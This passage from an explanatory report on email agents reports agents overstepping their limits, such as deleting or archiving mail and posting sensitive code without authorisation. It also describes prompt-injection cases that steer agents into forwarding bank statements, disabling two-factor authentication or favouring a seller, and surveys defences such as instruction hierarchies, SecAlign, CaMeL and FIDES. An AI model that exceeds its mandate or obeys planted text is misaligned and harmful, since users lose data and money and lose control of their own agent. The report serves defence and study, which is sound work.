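OpenClaw's deletion of Summer Yue's emails is not the only case of an agent overstepping without an attacker. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) begins with a user called Emily, who asks her agent which work emails she could archive or delete. By the time the agent gives her a list, it has already archived several threads and deleted some messages. Emily had asked only for suggestions, but a safety test that looked for damage would have found nothing wrong because the emails were all unimportant.

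Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark, AuthorizationBench, to measure this. They collected 44 documented cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions and wrote a short specification for each, listing the user's instruction, the criteria for completing the task, and the actions that would exceed the user's authorisation. In one case, the user asks for help with a programming error and allows the agent to consult a forum. The agent finds the fix but also posts a reply containing sensitive code from the user's account.

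The researchers then varied the setting, the stakes and the source of pressure to create 286 tasks. The test environment does not block the forbidden actions, and a simulated user answers if the agent asks a question. They ran every task on four models, at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs. A language model judged the results. A human reviewer who checked 100 runs agreed with 97% of its decisions about authorisation.

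Agents went beyond their authorisation in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol in its best configuration to 26.6% for GLM 5.3 in its worst. Agents completed the task in 6,327 runs but took an unauthorised action in 1,209 of them. Completion rates were unrelated to rates of unauthorised action across the 24 configurations.

| Condition | Runs beyond authorisation |
|---|---|
| Low reasoning effort | 19.3% |
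| High reasoning effort | 19.1% |
| The unauthorised action would cause direct harm | 17.9% |
| It would cause no direct harm | 20.8% |
| The task contains a malicious injection | 17.6% |
| The task contains only ordinary pressure | 23.5% |
| The agent consulted the user before finishing | 14.0% |
| It did not | 21.6% |

The comparison between injections and ordinary pressure used 87 matched pairs of tasks, and the difference is unlikely to be chance. It shows that an agent can refuse a stranger's instructions and still exceed its mandate for other reasons. It does not show that attackers matter less than everyday confusion, because the injections were fixed examples that nobody revised to defeat a particular model, and developers train models specifically to resist such text.

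The 19 per cent rate of overstepping is a reasonable measure of how these models handle difficult boundaries, but not of how often users' agents overstep in daily use. Zhang and colleagues therefore overstate their result when they write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one to go beyond what she authorised. They started from cases in which an agent had already overstepped, so the tasks contain temptations that most errands lack. The rate may also miss some unauthorised actions, because the judge counted only those listed in each specification.

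Agents that asked the user first overstepped less often, even after the researchers adjusted for model, harness, effort and domain. Asking may not have caused the difference, since some tasks probably made the boundary more obvious, which prompted both a question and better behaviour. Unlike most people, the simulated user was also always available and refused every unauthorised proposal.

### Steering an agent within its mandate

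The second study of October 2026, *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* by Wang, Wang and colleagues, examines companies that want an agent to recommend their product. The agent does nothing its user has forbidden. The provider in this study is the seller, rather than the company that makes the agent, and it controls only the text attached to its own product. It cannot see the user's private information or change the facts about any product, and the user makes the final choice.

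The text contains instructions to the agent, so it is still an injection. But the seller asks only for things within the agent's job, which is to recommend something. The instructions have up to three aims: to keep the agent's attention on the product, to have it connect the product to what it knows about the user, and to have it offer help with the next step, such as a setup checklist. The seller does not need to know anything about the user, because the agent fills in the personal details.

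Wang and colleagues tested this with GPT-5 as the assistant in three research environments for agents that make suggestions unprompted. Six other model configurations played the users, one of them also GPT-5. Each combination went through 144 scenarios, with three products to choose from, and the researchers compared neutral product text with text containing all three kinds of instruction. The averages across the six simulated users were as follows, with gains calculated before rounding:

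| Environment | Users chose the product, neutral text | With the seller's instructions | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARE | 9.5% | 86.9% | 77.4 |
| TGL | 15.9% | 62.8% | 47.0 |
| ProPerSim | 27.0% | 60.6% | 33.7 |

Personal relevance accounted for much of the effect. When GPT-5 simulated the users in PARE, 43.8% of them chose the product if the instructions only focused attention on it, compared with 79.9% if the instructions also tied it to the user's circumstances. In a separate test on 43 scenarios, lengthening the impersonal recommendation from 446 to 970 words raised acceptance only from 55.8% to 60.5%, while a personal recommendation of 338 words reached 90.7%.

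These gains partly reflect better recommendations. In PARE and TGL, the assistant made almost no use of the user's private information when the text was neutral, so the seller's instructions also led it to use information that a good assistant should have used anyway. ProPerSim supplies that information automatically, so its gain of 33.7 points, the smallest, is the best estimate of the seller's influence alone. However, language models played the users, and their choices may not resemble real people's. The estimate also covers only cases where the product met the user's basic requirements.

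The researchers also tested 25 longer conversations about commitments such as unpaid duties or event attendance, with GPT-5 on both sides. With the instructions, the assistant supported the outside party's goal at least once in 92% of conversations, compared with 32% without them. The simulated user fully agreed in 24% of conversations (six) with the instructions and 8% (two) without them.

If a human broker gave such advice, the obvious explanation would be a commission from the seller, which the law could ban or make the broker disclose. Here the assistant receives nothing, so there is no payment to ban or disclose.

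### Making someone answerable

If incentives cannot influence the software, they have to influence a person or a company. Kolt argues that agency law, the rules about acting on someone's behalf, identifies the right problems even where its usual remedies fail. His example is a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The user does not specify which platforms the agent may use, when it must report back or whether it may delegate work to other agents. Kolt wants new technical and legal infrastructure to support the principles of inclusivity, visibility and liability.

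In 2025, Tobin South and colleagues proposed a system of authenticated delegation that extends OAuth with credentials identifying the user, the agent and the authority the user has given the agent, so that an outside service could check all three. Surapani and colleagues set a similar standard, that every important action should be traceable to a human principal, limited to what that person delegated, and open to challenge afterwards. They found few documented systems that reliably meet all three conditions.

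Checking identities would not have stopped the resignation letter, because both identities were genuine. Only a recorded mandate as specific as the user's request for an out-of-office reply could have exposed the mismatch. Verified identity mostly helps afterwards, by showing whose agent acted and whom to ask about it.

Agency law has its own terms for the limits of a mandate. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, the American Law Institute's summary of US common law, distinguishes two kinds of authority:

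- An agent has actual authority when it reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it to act in this way.
- It has apparent authority when an outsider reasonably believes that it may act for the principal, and that belief traces back to something the principal said or did.

An agent also owes its principal a duty of loyalty, which means acting for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the job. An assistant who knowingly followed a competitor's instructions would breach this duty, and the principal could sue.

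Software does not fit this scheme easily. The Restatement's definition, which Kolt quotes, requires both parties to consent to the relationship. According to an accompanying comment, a computer program cannot legally be an agent and is instead a tool of the person using it. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) surveys proposals to change this, including one to amend the law so that it recognises programs as agents. Another proposal is to design agents that refuse illegal actions even when their principals order them. That would help little against injections, which can make an agent do something legal that the user does not want, such as resigning on the user's behalf. The survey also notes that this debate relies heavily on common law and leaves out countries with other legal systems.

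### Who bears the loss

Suppose a stranger's email causes a small business owner's agent to order forty office chairs from her usual supplier. The supplier knows nothing about the email and delivers them. The owner never authorised the order, so the agent had no actual authority in any ordinary sense. But the order came from her real address, and she had let the agent place orders before, so the supplier has a good argument from apparent authority. If a court treats the agent as a tool instead, the supplier can argue that the order was hers.

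She would reply that a forged order would not bind her, and that a stranger was behind this one too. A hijacked order falls between a forged one and a genuine one, because the stranger chose the content but her own system sent it using access she had granted. Her position is much stronger if the supplier planted the email, since the supplier could not then reasonably have believed that she wanted the chairs.

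Each party could be made to bear the loss for different reasons. The user chose to connect the agent, benefits from it, and can restrict its access. The supplier could have phoned to confirm an unusual order. The provider chose the default settings, knows far more than the other two about how often injections succeed, and can spread the cost over millions of customers. Making the provider pay would also give it a reason to invest in safeguards that users cannot inspect. But it might respond by removing useful features or charging careful users for the mistakes of careless ones.

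It seems fair to expect a supplier to do some checking when a business places a large order. The case for putting most of the loss on the provider is stronger when the user is an ordinary consumer, who has little ability to judge the risk. The attacker ought to pay in every case, but victims would have to find him before they could recover anything.

### What the law has settled

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every US state except New York has adopted, allows programs to form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar rule, but only if the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. The federal act does not specify whether a hijacked agent's action is attributable to its user.

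The 1999 model law also sometimes lets a person who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's program undo the transaction, if the program gave no opportunity to correct the error. This protects a customer who types the wrong quantity into a shop's website, but not a user whose own agent orders the wrong thing.

Regulation E, which covers electronic transfers from US consumers' accounts, generally makes a bank bear most of the loss from an unauthorised transfer if the customer reports it promptly. This protection excludes transfers by a person to whom the customer gave the means of access, unless she has told the bank to stop accepting them. A bank could argue that a user who connected an agent to her account gave it the means of access. She could answer that a program is not a "person", and that the person behind the transfer was the attacker, to whom she gave no access. The regulation's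 wording does not settle the argument.

Courts and legislatures have been less willing to let companies blame their software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible after its website chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, although Air Canada had suggested that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions do not bind other courts, and the case did not involve tampering by a third party. In California, a law in force since January 2026 bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that someone else was at fault, so a provider could blame the attacker or a user who granted too much access.

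The European Union has gone further towards making providers liable. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer cannot reduce its liability by showing that a third party, such as an attacker, also contributed to the damage. The claimant must still show that the product was defective, and it is unclear whether a model that resists 199 of 200 prompt injections would count as defective. The directive covers only some kinds of damage, including injury, property damage and the loss of personal data files. A user might have a claim under it if a hijacked agent deleted her family photographs, but she would have to rely on other law if the agent sent her savings to a stranger.

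## Training the model to know whose instructions count

A provider can try to prevent these losses by training the model to act on its user's instructions and to treat everyone else's as information. If the training worked perfectly, an agent could safely read any email, whatever instructions the email contained.

### Why put the defence in the model

Suppose two emails arrive in the same inbox, each asking for a copy of an invoice. One is from the accountant who has asked every quarter for six years. The other is from a fraudster who found the accountant's name on a website. The mail service would receive a similar request to forward a file in either case. A rule that allowed forwarding only to known addresses would stop the fraudster, but it would also block the accountant when she moved to a new firm. Only the model has the user's request, the new email and any old correspondence it has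 looked up in a single context, so it is the part of the system best placed to tell the two apart.

People give agents jobs that nobody foresaw, so developers cannot write a rule for each one. Training also protects every application built on the model, including those whose developers add no checks of their own.

In its December 2025 post on Atlas, OpenAI said it wanted people to trust the agent as they would a "highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend". Such a colleague can open a fraudulent letter, describe it accurately and throw it away without consulting a list of forbidden letters.

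Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, makes a more general case for judgment, which is less predictable than rules but can adapt to situations that rules often fail to anticipate. But Anthropic also lists conditions that favour clear rules, such as when errors would do severe harm, or when a lack of firm commitments might encourage manipulation. An inbox that any stranger can write to seems to meet both conditions. So it makes sense that Anthropic and OpenAI have each included a fairly firm rule about third-party content in documents that otherwise leave a lot to judgment.

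### OpenAI's chain of command

OpenAI publishes how it intends its models to behave in the Model Spec. On 29 October 2026 it reorganised the document around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment for situations their instructions do not address. OpenAI kept its ranking of instructions, which it calls the chain of command. The blogger thezvi compared the new text with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged".

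OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the edition of October 2025, gives the ranking in full:

| Level | Where the instruction comes from |
|---|---|
| Root | Fixed rules in the Spec, which nobody can override |
| System | OpenAI, through the Spec or a system message |
| Developer | The company or person building the application |
| User | The person using it |
| Guideline | Defaults in the Spec that context alone can override |
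| No authority | Tool outputs, the model's own earlier messages, quoted text, images and file attachments |

To decide what to do, the model should collect the candidate instructions, which are those in the Spec and in the unquoted text of system, developer and user messages. It should then discard any that conflict with a higher-level instruction, any that a later message at the same level replaces, and any that look like mistakes. An email the agent fetches is a tool output, so a demand inside it is not a candidate. The model should treat the demand as information unless an instruction with authority delegates some of that authority to the email.

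Users often delegate in this way. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user tells the assistant to follow the security instructions on her company's internal wiki. An attacker has added instructions to switch off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrative access. The assistant should point these out and ask her to confirm before it changes anything.

Delegation can also be implicit. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describes a clarification from October 2025 that lets models treat relevant tool outputs as having implicit authority in some cases, if this fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. An agent that answers email could hardly work without this exception, but it makes the bottom row of the table less strict than it looks. An email's authority now depends partly on what the user intended, which an instruction like "tidy my inbox" leaves mostly unspecified.

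In another of OpenAI's examples, a user pastes in an article about productivity and asks for help with an email summarising it. The last line of the pasted text is an instruction to search her mail for social security numbers and forward them to someone. Because she pasted the article without quotation marks, that line formally has the same authority as her own words. Under a separate rule in the Spec, the model should ask before taking any consequential step when the origin of an instruction is unclear. It should therefore write the summary, mention the odd request, and forward nothing unless she asks again. OpenAI also advises developers to put untrusted text in specially marked blocks, because without such formatting the text can be extremely difficult for a model to distinguish from the developer's instructions.

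The chain of command also covers vague requests. According to OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec*, an agent should fill in missing details itself while carefully controlling the effects of its actions. In an example from the 2025 edition, a user asks for help unsubscribing from newsletters and deleting old promotional mail. The approved response offers to show her the list first and to archive the promotions instead of deleting them. The example illustrated a root rule, but thezvi reports that the new edition makes that rule a user-level principle, which a user can explicitly override. That seems reasonable for someone who knows what she wants deleted, but if the model mistook a stranger's text for hers, the stranger could override the rule too.

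The new edition lists manipulation by third parties as a separate risk, whereas the old one included it under misaligned goals. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes one of the new examples, in which a user lets ChatGPT pay a supplier's recurring invoices of under $5,000 without asking. ChatGPT must still stop if there is a problem with the bank details. The payment is within the agent's permissions and apparently within its mandate, so the only warning is in the content of the invoice.

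These documents describe how OpenAI wants its models to behave, but the models do not always behave that way. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec and that it is exploring new training methods.

### Who counts as a principal for Claude

Anthropic published its constitution on 21 January 2026, according to Mor, Abend and colleagues in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. The document names three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and users. Claude should generally trust them in that order, but Anthropic says this is not a strict hierarchy and that operators cannot override some things users are entitled to.

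All other sources are non-principals. They include other people in the conversation, other AI agents, and what Anthropic calls conversational inputs, such as documents, search results and tool results. Claude should treat instructions in these inputs as information. In Anthropic's example, a user shares an email that contains instructions. Claude should not follow them directly, but it should consider that the email contains them when deciding how to act on its principals' guidance.

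The same rule applies when one copy of Claude directs others. The copy in charge acts as the principal of its helpers, but whatever they send back is a conversational input. So if an injection hijacks a helper that is reading email, the attacker's instructions should gain no authority when the helper reports back. Claude should also be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic, because a stranger could otherwise use such a claim to get the highest level of trust.

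Claude should still consider the interests of strangers, though it does not take instructions from them. If it negotiates for a user, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing them. For a mail agent, this would mean declining a stranger's request politely and without inventing an excuse.

### One email under both sets of rules

Suppose a user asks her agent to tidy her inbox and answer any emails that need a reply. In one email, a conference organiser asks her to confirm that she will speak on Friday, and to send last month's bank statement to a second address so that his office can refund her train fare.

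Under the Model Spec, the email is a tool output and has no authority of its own. The agent should follow the user's instruction, which covers answering mail. If her calendar shows that she has agreed to speak, that includes confirming. She said nothing about sending financial records, and the agent cannot take back a bank statement once it is sent, so it should ask her before sending the statement.

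Under Anthropic's constitution, the organiser is not one of Claude's principals. Claude learns from his email what he wants, and then has to work out what the user would want done about it. She would presumably want to confirm the talk, and to hear about the request for a bank statement before anyone acted on it.

So both documents lead to the same behaviour here, despite their different styles. thezvi contrasts the Spec's rules for action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the two have moved further apart.

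Both establish whose wishes count, but the agent still has to find out what those wishes are. Some organisers may need proof of a bank account, and this user may have sent them statements before. If the request was honest, asking her takes a minute of her time, a minor inconvenience compared with sending her statement to a fraudster. But if the agent asked about every such email, she would soon be handling most of the inbox herself.

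### Training a ranking

A model does not necessarily follow written rules about whose instructions count. Ye and colleagues found that a text's style can still influence a model more than its role marker does, and developers try to correct this with further training on examples of conflicting instructions.

Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI set out the basic method in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). They compared the language models of the time to an operating system that runs every program in kernel mode, with unrestricted access to the machine. Operating systems normally give programs different privileges, and the paper proposed that a model should likewise defer to the more privileged instruction when two conflict.

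The researchers generated two kinds of training example. In the first, instructions at different levels of privilege were compatible. The researchers split a request, such as one for a twenty-line poem in Spanish, into parts, placed the parts at different levels and trained the model to satisfy all of them. In the second, the instructions conflicted, and the researchers trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the less privileged one. For web pages and other tool results, they made the simplifying assumption that the model should ignore every instruction.

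Training GPT-3.5 with this method improved its resistance to attempts to extract the developer's confidential instructions by 63%. Resistance to jailbreaks, in which users try to get around a model's safety rules, improved by more than 30%, although the training included no jailbreaks. The trained model also wrongly refused some harmless requests.

The comparison with an operating system is limited because training only makes the model more likely to favour one kind of text over another, whereas a processor enforces kernel mode and will not run a privileged command for an ordinary program.

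OpenAI has since added levels to the ranking. OpenAI says that in September 2025 it separated the fixed rules from the system level and placed them above it. Two months later, it still named the instruction hierarchy as part of its safety training against injections. Published research has been slower to add levels. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) claims that no earlier published method trained a hierarchy of more than three or four levels, and proposes one with five. The proposed method also weights violations by seriousness, so a tool output that overrides a platform's safety rules counts as worse than a conflict between lower levels.

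### Training on pairs of answers

That method builds on preference training, in which the developer shows the model two answers to the same input and trains it to favour one of them. Sizhe Chen and colleagues applied this to prompt injection in *SecAlign* (2024). Translated to an inbox, one of their training pairs would look like this:

| Part of the example | Content |
|---|---|
| The user's instruction | Summarise this email |
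| The third-party content | A supplier's note that deliveries will move to Tuesday, with an added request for a list of the user's recent payments |
| The preferred answer | Deliveries will move to Tuesday |
| The rejected answer | A list of recent payments |

The researchers could produce such pairs automatically. They took exercises from a public training set and planted the instruction from one in the data of another, so they knew in advance which answer in each pair was right.

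The training uses a technique called direct preference optimisation. Let *x* be the whole input, including the injection, *y*⁺ the preferred answer and *y*⁻ the rejected one. The model in training, π, gives each answer a probability, as does π₀, a frozen copy of the model from before the training. The training adjusts π to reduce the following loss:

loss = −log σ( β [ log( π(*y*⁺|*x*) / π₀(*y*⁺|*x*) ) − log( π(*y*⁻|*x*) / π₀(*y*⁻|*x*) ) ] )

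The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly a change in the probabilities affects the loss. At the start, π and π₀ are identical, so both logarithms inside the square brackets are zero and the loss is about 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the summary and cuts the probability of the payment list to a tenth of what it was, the loss falls to about 0.55 with β at 0.1. The second logarithm makes obeying the injection less likely, whereas ordinary training on good examples would only make the summary more likely.

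Chen and colleagues reported that their method reduced the success rates of various injections to below 10%, even for attacks much more sophisticated than those in the training data. The models remained about as useful as before on the researchers' general tests.

These pairs teach a model to ignore any instruction that appears in the data. That works for summarizing a document but less well for handling ordinary business email.

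### Training against an automated attacker

Researchers who write the injections in advance can train a model only on attacks they thought of. OpenAI's answer is to have a second model look for new ones. It found the resignation-letter attack on Atlas in this way, and OpenAI describes the process as a loop:

1. The attacker model proposes an injection intended to make the agent do something harmful.
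2. A simulator runs the agent against it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
3. The attacker model revises its attempt, and can repeat the simulation several times before it settles on a final version.
4. Reinforcement learning rewards the attacker model for attacks that succeed, so it improves with practice.
5. OpenAI trains a new version of the agent on the strongest attacks, giving priority to those that defeat the current version.

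The record in step 2 is valuable because it shows where an attempt failed. If the attacker model received only the result that the agent had not sent the money, the feedback would be the same whether the agent had recognised the injection or never opened the email. Many harmful tasks also take many steps, so feedback based only on success would come late and rarely.

OpenAI has an advantage over outside attackers because it can see the agent's full reasoning, which it does not show to the public. It also expects the attacker model to improve along with its underlying models, so the tests should become harder as agents become more capable. When the company sees a new kind of attack in real use, it can add that attack to the loop.

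OpenAI says the attacker model can lead an agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps, and has found strategies that neither the company's human testers nor outside reports had identified. The company gave the retrained agent to all Atlas users in December 2025. It did not publish success rates from before and after the retraining, so its announcement is evidence that the loop finds real weaknesses but doesn't show how much safer the agent became.

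### A preference without a guarantee

These training methods can make a harmful action very unlikely, but none can rule it out. More worryingly, nobody can say how unlikely the action is when an email differs from everything in the training data.

OpenAI largely accepts this. It says that deterministic guarantees are challenging because of the nature of prompt injection, and that the problem, like online scams, will probably never be fully "solved". But it argues that defenders can keep making attacks harder. Each round of the loop removes some attacks that used to work, and attackers then have to find others without OpenAI's computing power or access to the agent's reasoning. OpenAI also runs separate monitoring programs, which it can update quickly to block a new attack.

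This is a reasonable reply for ordinary fraud, since most criminals give up on a target that takes too much work. It is weaker for email, because sending another message takes almost no effort. An attacker who finds one injection that works could try it on every user of the same agent until the provider notices. Training can make that injection harder to find, but the attacker needs to find another only when a new version of the agent stops the old one from working. The protection therefore depends heavily on how quickly the provider discovers an attack and retrains the agent.

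## Enforcing limits outside the model

Engineers who build limits outside the model assume that a malicious email will eventually trick it despite its training, so they try to limit the harm it can then do. In OpenAI's demonstration, the planted email would have led only to an unsent letter if ordinary software had held every message to the chief executive until the user approved it.

Enforcing limits outside the model suits email, where an attacker can easily try again. A program that blocks all forwarding to unknown addresses works the same way on every attempt. It also stops the agent from forwarding something to a stranger by mistake.

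### Three powers that are dangerous together

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned users against giving an agent three powers at once:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control
- a way to communicate with the outside world that could carry the data away

An inbox agent normally has all three. The mailbox is full of private data, anyone can add to it by sending an email, and the agent can send messages. If any one of the three were missing, an attacker could not use the agent to steal data. Willison lists more than a dozen products that had this weakness between 2023 and 2025. Their vendors fixed almost all of them quickly, usually by blocking the route data could leave by, but no vendor can do this for users who combine tools from different companies. Willison also distrusts products that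 claim to detect 95% of attacks, a rate he calls a failing grade in web security.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the same idea into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have at most two of three properties in any one session: processing untrustworthy input, having access to private data or sensitive systems, and being able to change things or communicate externally. The third property is broader than Willison's because it includes making changes. If an agent can delete mail but not send it, an injection cannot make it leak a bank statement but could still make it delete an overdue bill.

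Meta works through the rule for an imaginary assistant called Email-Bot. For a user who wants her inbox tidied and answered, each option has a different price:

| Power removed | How the developer removes it | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Reading strangers' text | The agent processes only mail from trusted senders, such as close friends | Help with everyone else's mail |
| Reaching private data | The agent runs in a test environment without her real mail | The task itself |
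| Acting freely | The agent sends only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | Unattended replies to new correspondents |

Only the last option leaves her with a useful inbox agent. The rule is also stricter than the example, because even archiving a message changes the mailbox and would need approval. A developer could reasonably exempt steps the user can easily undo.

If a task needs all three properties, Meta requires supervision by a person or another reliable check. An agent can also give up one power as it gains another, for instance by researching on the open web and then losing the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The Frontier Model Forum suggests a milder version of the second option, giving the agent access to only part of the mailbox. Developers should test such restrictions, since *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026)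 found that permission settings in coding agents do not always remove the power they seem to remove.

### One model plans and another reads

The Rule of Two treats an agent as a single unit, but a developer can also divide its powers between two models. Willison proposed this in 2023 as the dual LLM pattern, and *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes it. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, while a quarantined model without tool access reads untrusted text. Ordinary software passes results between them as named variables, and the privileged model handles the names without seeing the contents.

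CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, uses two models. The planning model sees only the user's request and writes a complete program before the agent opens any mail. A quarantined model reads the mail. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the program is in a restricted language similar to Python, and a purpose-built interpreter runs it, tracks where each piece of data came from and enforces security policies.

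Suppose the user asks the agent to send Sam a summary of this week's emails about the school trip. In simplified form, the program might look like this:

```
emails  = search_mail("school trip", this_week)
summary = reader("Summarise these messages", emails)
send_email(to = address_book("Sam"), body = summary)
```

The request then goes through the system as follows:

1. The planning model writes the three lines. It has seen the user's sentence and the list of tools, but no email.
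2. The interpreter runs the search and records that the messages came from outside senders.
3. The quarantined model summarises them. The interpreter records that the summary derives from those messages.
4. Before sending, the interpreter checks its policy. A sensible policy might require the recipient's address to come from the user or her address book, as Sam's does.
5. The interpreter sends the summary to Sam.

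Suppose one of the messages contains an instruction to collect the user's bank statements and send them to a stranger. The quarantined model may well follow the instruction, but it can only return text. The program has no line that looks for bank statements, and the planning model never receives the message that might have led it to add one.

Provenance matters more if the user asks the agent to reply to whatever address the organiser gives in his email, because the address then comes from third-party content. The interpreter records that source, so a policy can block the message.

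The Frontier Model Forum calls CaMeL's guarantee deterministic because the interpreter enforces the policy while the program runs, without relying on an AI model to recognise an attack. The email cannot add a step to the program, however persuasive it is. But the guarantee covers only the agent's actions and the movement of data, so a planted email could still make the summary give Sam the wrong meeting place. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add that such designs do not protect a user who unknowingly pastes hostile text into her own request, because the planning model reads that request.

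### Labels for trust and secrecy

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) notes that FIDES, a system from Microsoft, also builds on Willison's pattern. Its planning model chooses one step at a time, like an ordinary agent, instead of writing a whole program in advance. Software checks each step using information-flow control, which labels data by source and sensitivity and blocks actions that would send it where the labels forbid.

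Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data two labels. One marks it as trusted or untrusted, and the other lists the people who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, *x* and *y*, the result is trusted only if both were, and its permitted readers are those the two have in common:

readers(*x* + *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

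For example, suppose only the user and her personnel department are allowed to read a payroll email, and only the user and a contractor are allowed to read a project update. Then only the user is allowed to read a summary of both.

Before the agent acts, the software can check two policies:

- A consequential action may go ahead only if the decision to take it, and the details of the action, come from trusted data.
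- A message may go out only if *R* ⊆ *S*, where *R* is the set of people who will receive it and *S* is the set of people allowed to read its contents.

The second policy would limit the damage from a hijacking, because the hijacked agent could send data only to recipients already entitled to see it. It would not prevent the hijacking by itself.

These policies block a lot of legitimate work when applied to an ordinary agent. Once the agent reads one email from a stranger, its whole context becomes untrusted and it can no longer take any consequential action. FIDES avoids this by storing the untrusted text in a variable. Only the variable's name enters the planning model's context, so the context stays trusted, and the model can still pass the name to a tool. Trusted data stays visible to the model.

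Sometimes the planning model needs to know something about the hidden text. In one of Costa and colleagues' examples, the user asks the agent to check her three latest emails for a meeting request and, if it finds one, to create a calendar event. FIDES can handle this in four steps:

1. The planning model has a separate model, which has no tools, check the emails for a meeting request. The software restricts the answer to yes or no.
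2. The planning model reads the answer.
3. If the answer is yes, the separate model extracts the date, time and participants into a fixed form, which stays hidden.
4. The planning model calls the calendar tool with the hidden form.

The policy has to make an exception here because the yes or no comes from untrusted text. Costa and colleagues consider this acceptable because a single yes or no is unlikely to carry an attack. A stranger could perhaps put a false meeting in the calendar but could not turn the task into a bank transfer.

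They tested FIDES on AgentDojo with OpenAI's GPT-4o. After they discounted cases that the benchmark had misjudged, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES without its policy checks and none against FIDES with them. The share of tasks completed when nobody attacked was as follows:

| Setting | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policy checks | FIDES with policy checks |
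|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

FIDES thus reduced utility by about 34 percentage points with GPT-4o, partly because the model sometimes confused variable names. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, and newer models would probably do better. But other failures were intentional, because many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is designed to prevent.

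The result of zero successful attacks also depends on the test setup. The researchers marked as untrusted exactly the fields where AgentDojo plants injections, whereas a company labelling real mail has to decide which fields to trust without knowing where an attack will appear. They also did not count attacks that altered text without changing the agent's actions or breaching confidentiality.

### Building narrower agents

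Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while they run on the current kind of language model. They recommend building agents that can do less. Their principle is that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They describe six design patterns, including the two behind CaMeL:

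| Pattern | What it forbids |
|---|---|
| Action selector | Returning the results of an action to the model, which only picks from a fixed list |
| Plan then execute | Changing the list of planned actions because of something the agent has read |
| Map-reduce | Letting the model that reads a document use harmful tools or pass on unchecked text |
| Dual LLM | Showing untrusted text to the model that can call tools |
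| Code then execute | Changing the program after the agent starts reading untrusted data |
| Context minimisation | Keeping the user's request in the context while the model writes its final answer |

The last pattern matters less for a personal inbox because it protects a business from its own customers, such as someone who tries to talk a sales chatbot into a large discount.

Map-reduce could handle much of a request like "tidy my inbox". A separate copy of the model would read each email and return one of a few fixed categories, such as newsletter, receipt or personal, and ordinary code would then file the message. A malicious email might cause its own misfiling but could not affect any other message. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reach the same conclusion about an agent that sorts a folder of files. A user who only wants her mail filed can therefore have an agent that has firm limits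 and is almost as useful.

Replying to email is harder to protect. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that an email and calendar assistant would lose little by planning in advance, because its choice of actions should very rarely depend on untrusted data. This fits one of their examples, in which the user wants to tell her regular collaborators about a holiday. It fits another less well, in which she asks the assistant to reply to an email with whatever information the sender has requested. A plan can fix the recipient of that reply, but the sender's email still determines its content. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious sender could use the reply to obtain private information from the user's other mail.

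### Rules that change with the request

A plan made in advance also fails when the agent has to read something to find a detail it needs. ROPE, published in August 2026, lets the agent read freely and change its plan, and checks only the actions that could do harm. Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ROPE*, describe four stages:

1. Before deployment, the developers list every tool that changes something or sends data out, and mark the inputs that could cause harm, such as the recipient of a payment. Each marked input gets a default rule about where its value may come from.
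2. When a request arrives, a language model called the router reads the request and some trusted facts about the account, but no third-party content. It adjusts the rules for this task and notes any sources the user named.
3. While the agent works, ordinary software records the origin of everything it reads. For an email, it relies on a sender identity that the mail service has authenticated.
4. Before each consequential action, another program checks the proposed values against the rules.

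In stage 4, the program allows the agent to use a tool *f* with inputs *x* only if

*xₚ* ∈ Admₜ( π(*f*, *p*) ) for every marked input *p*

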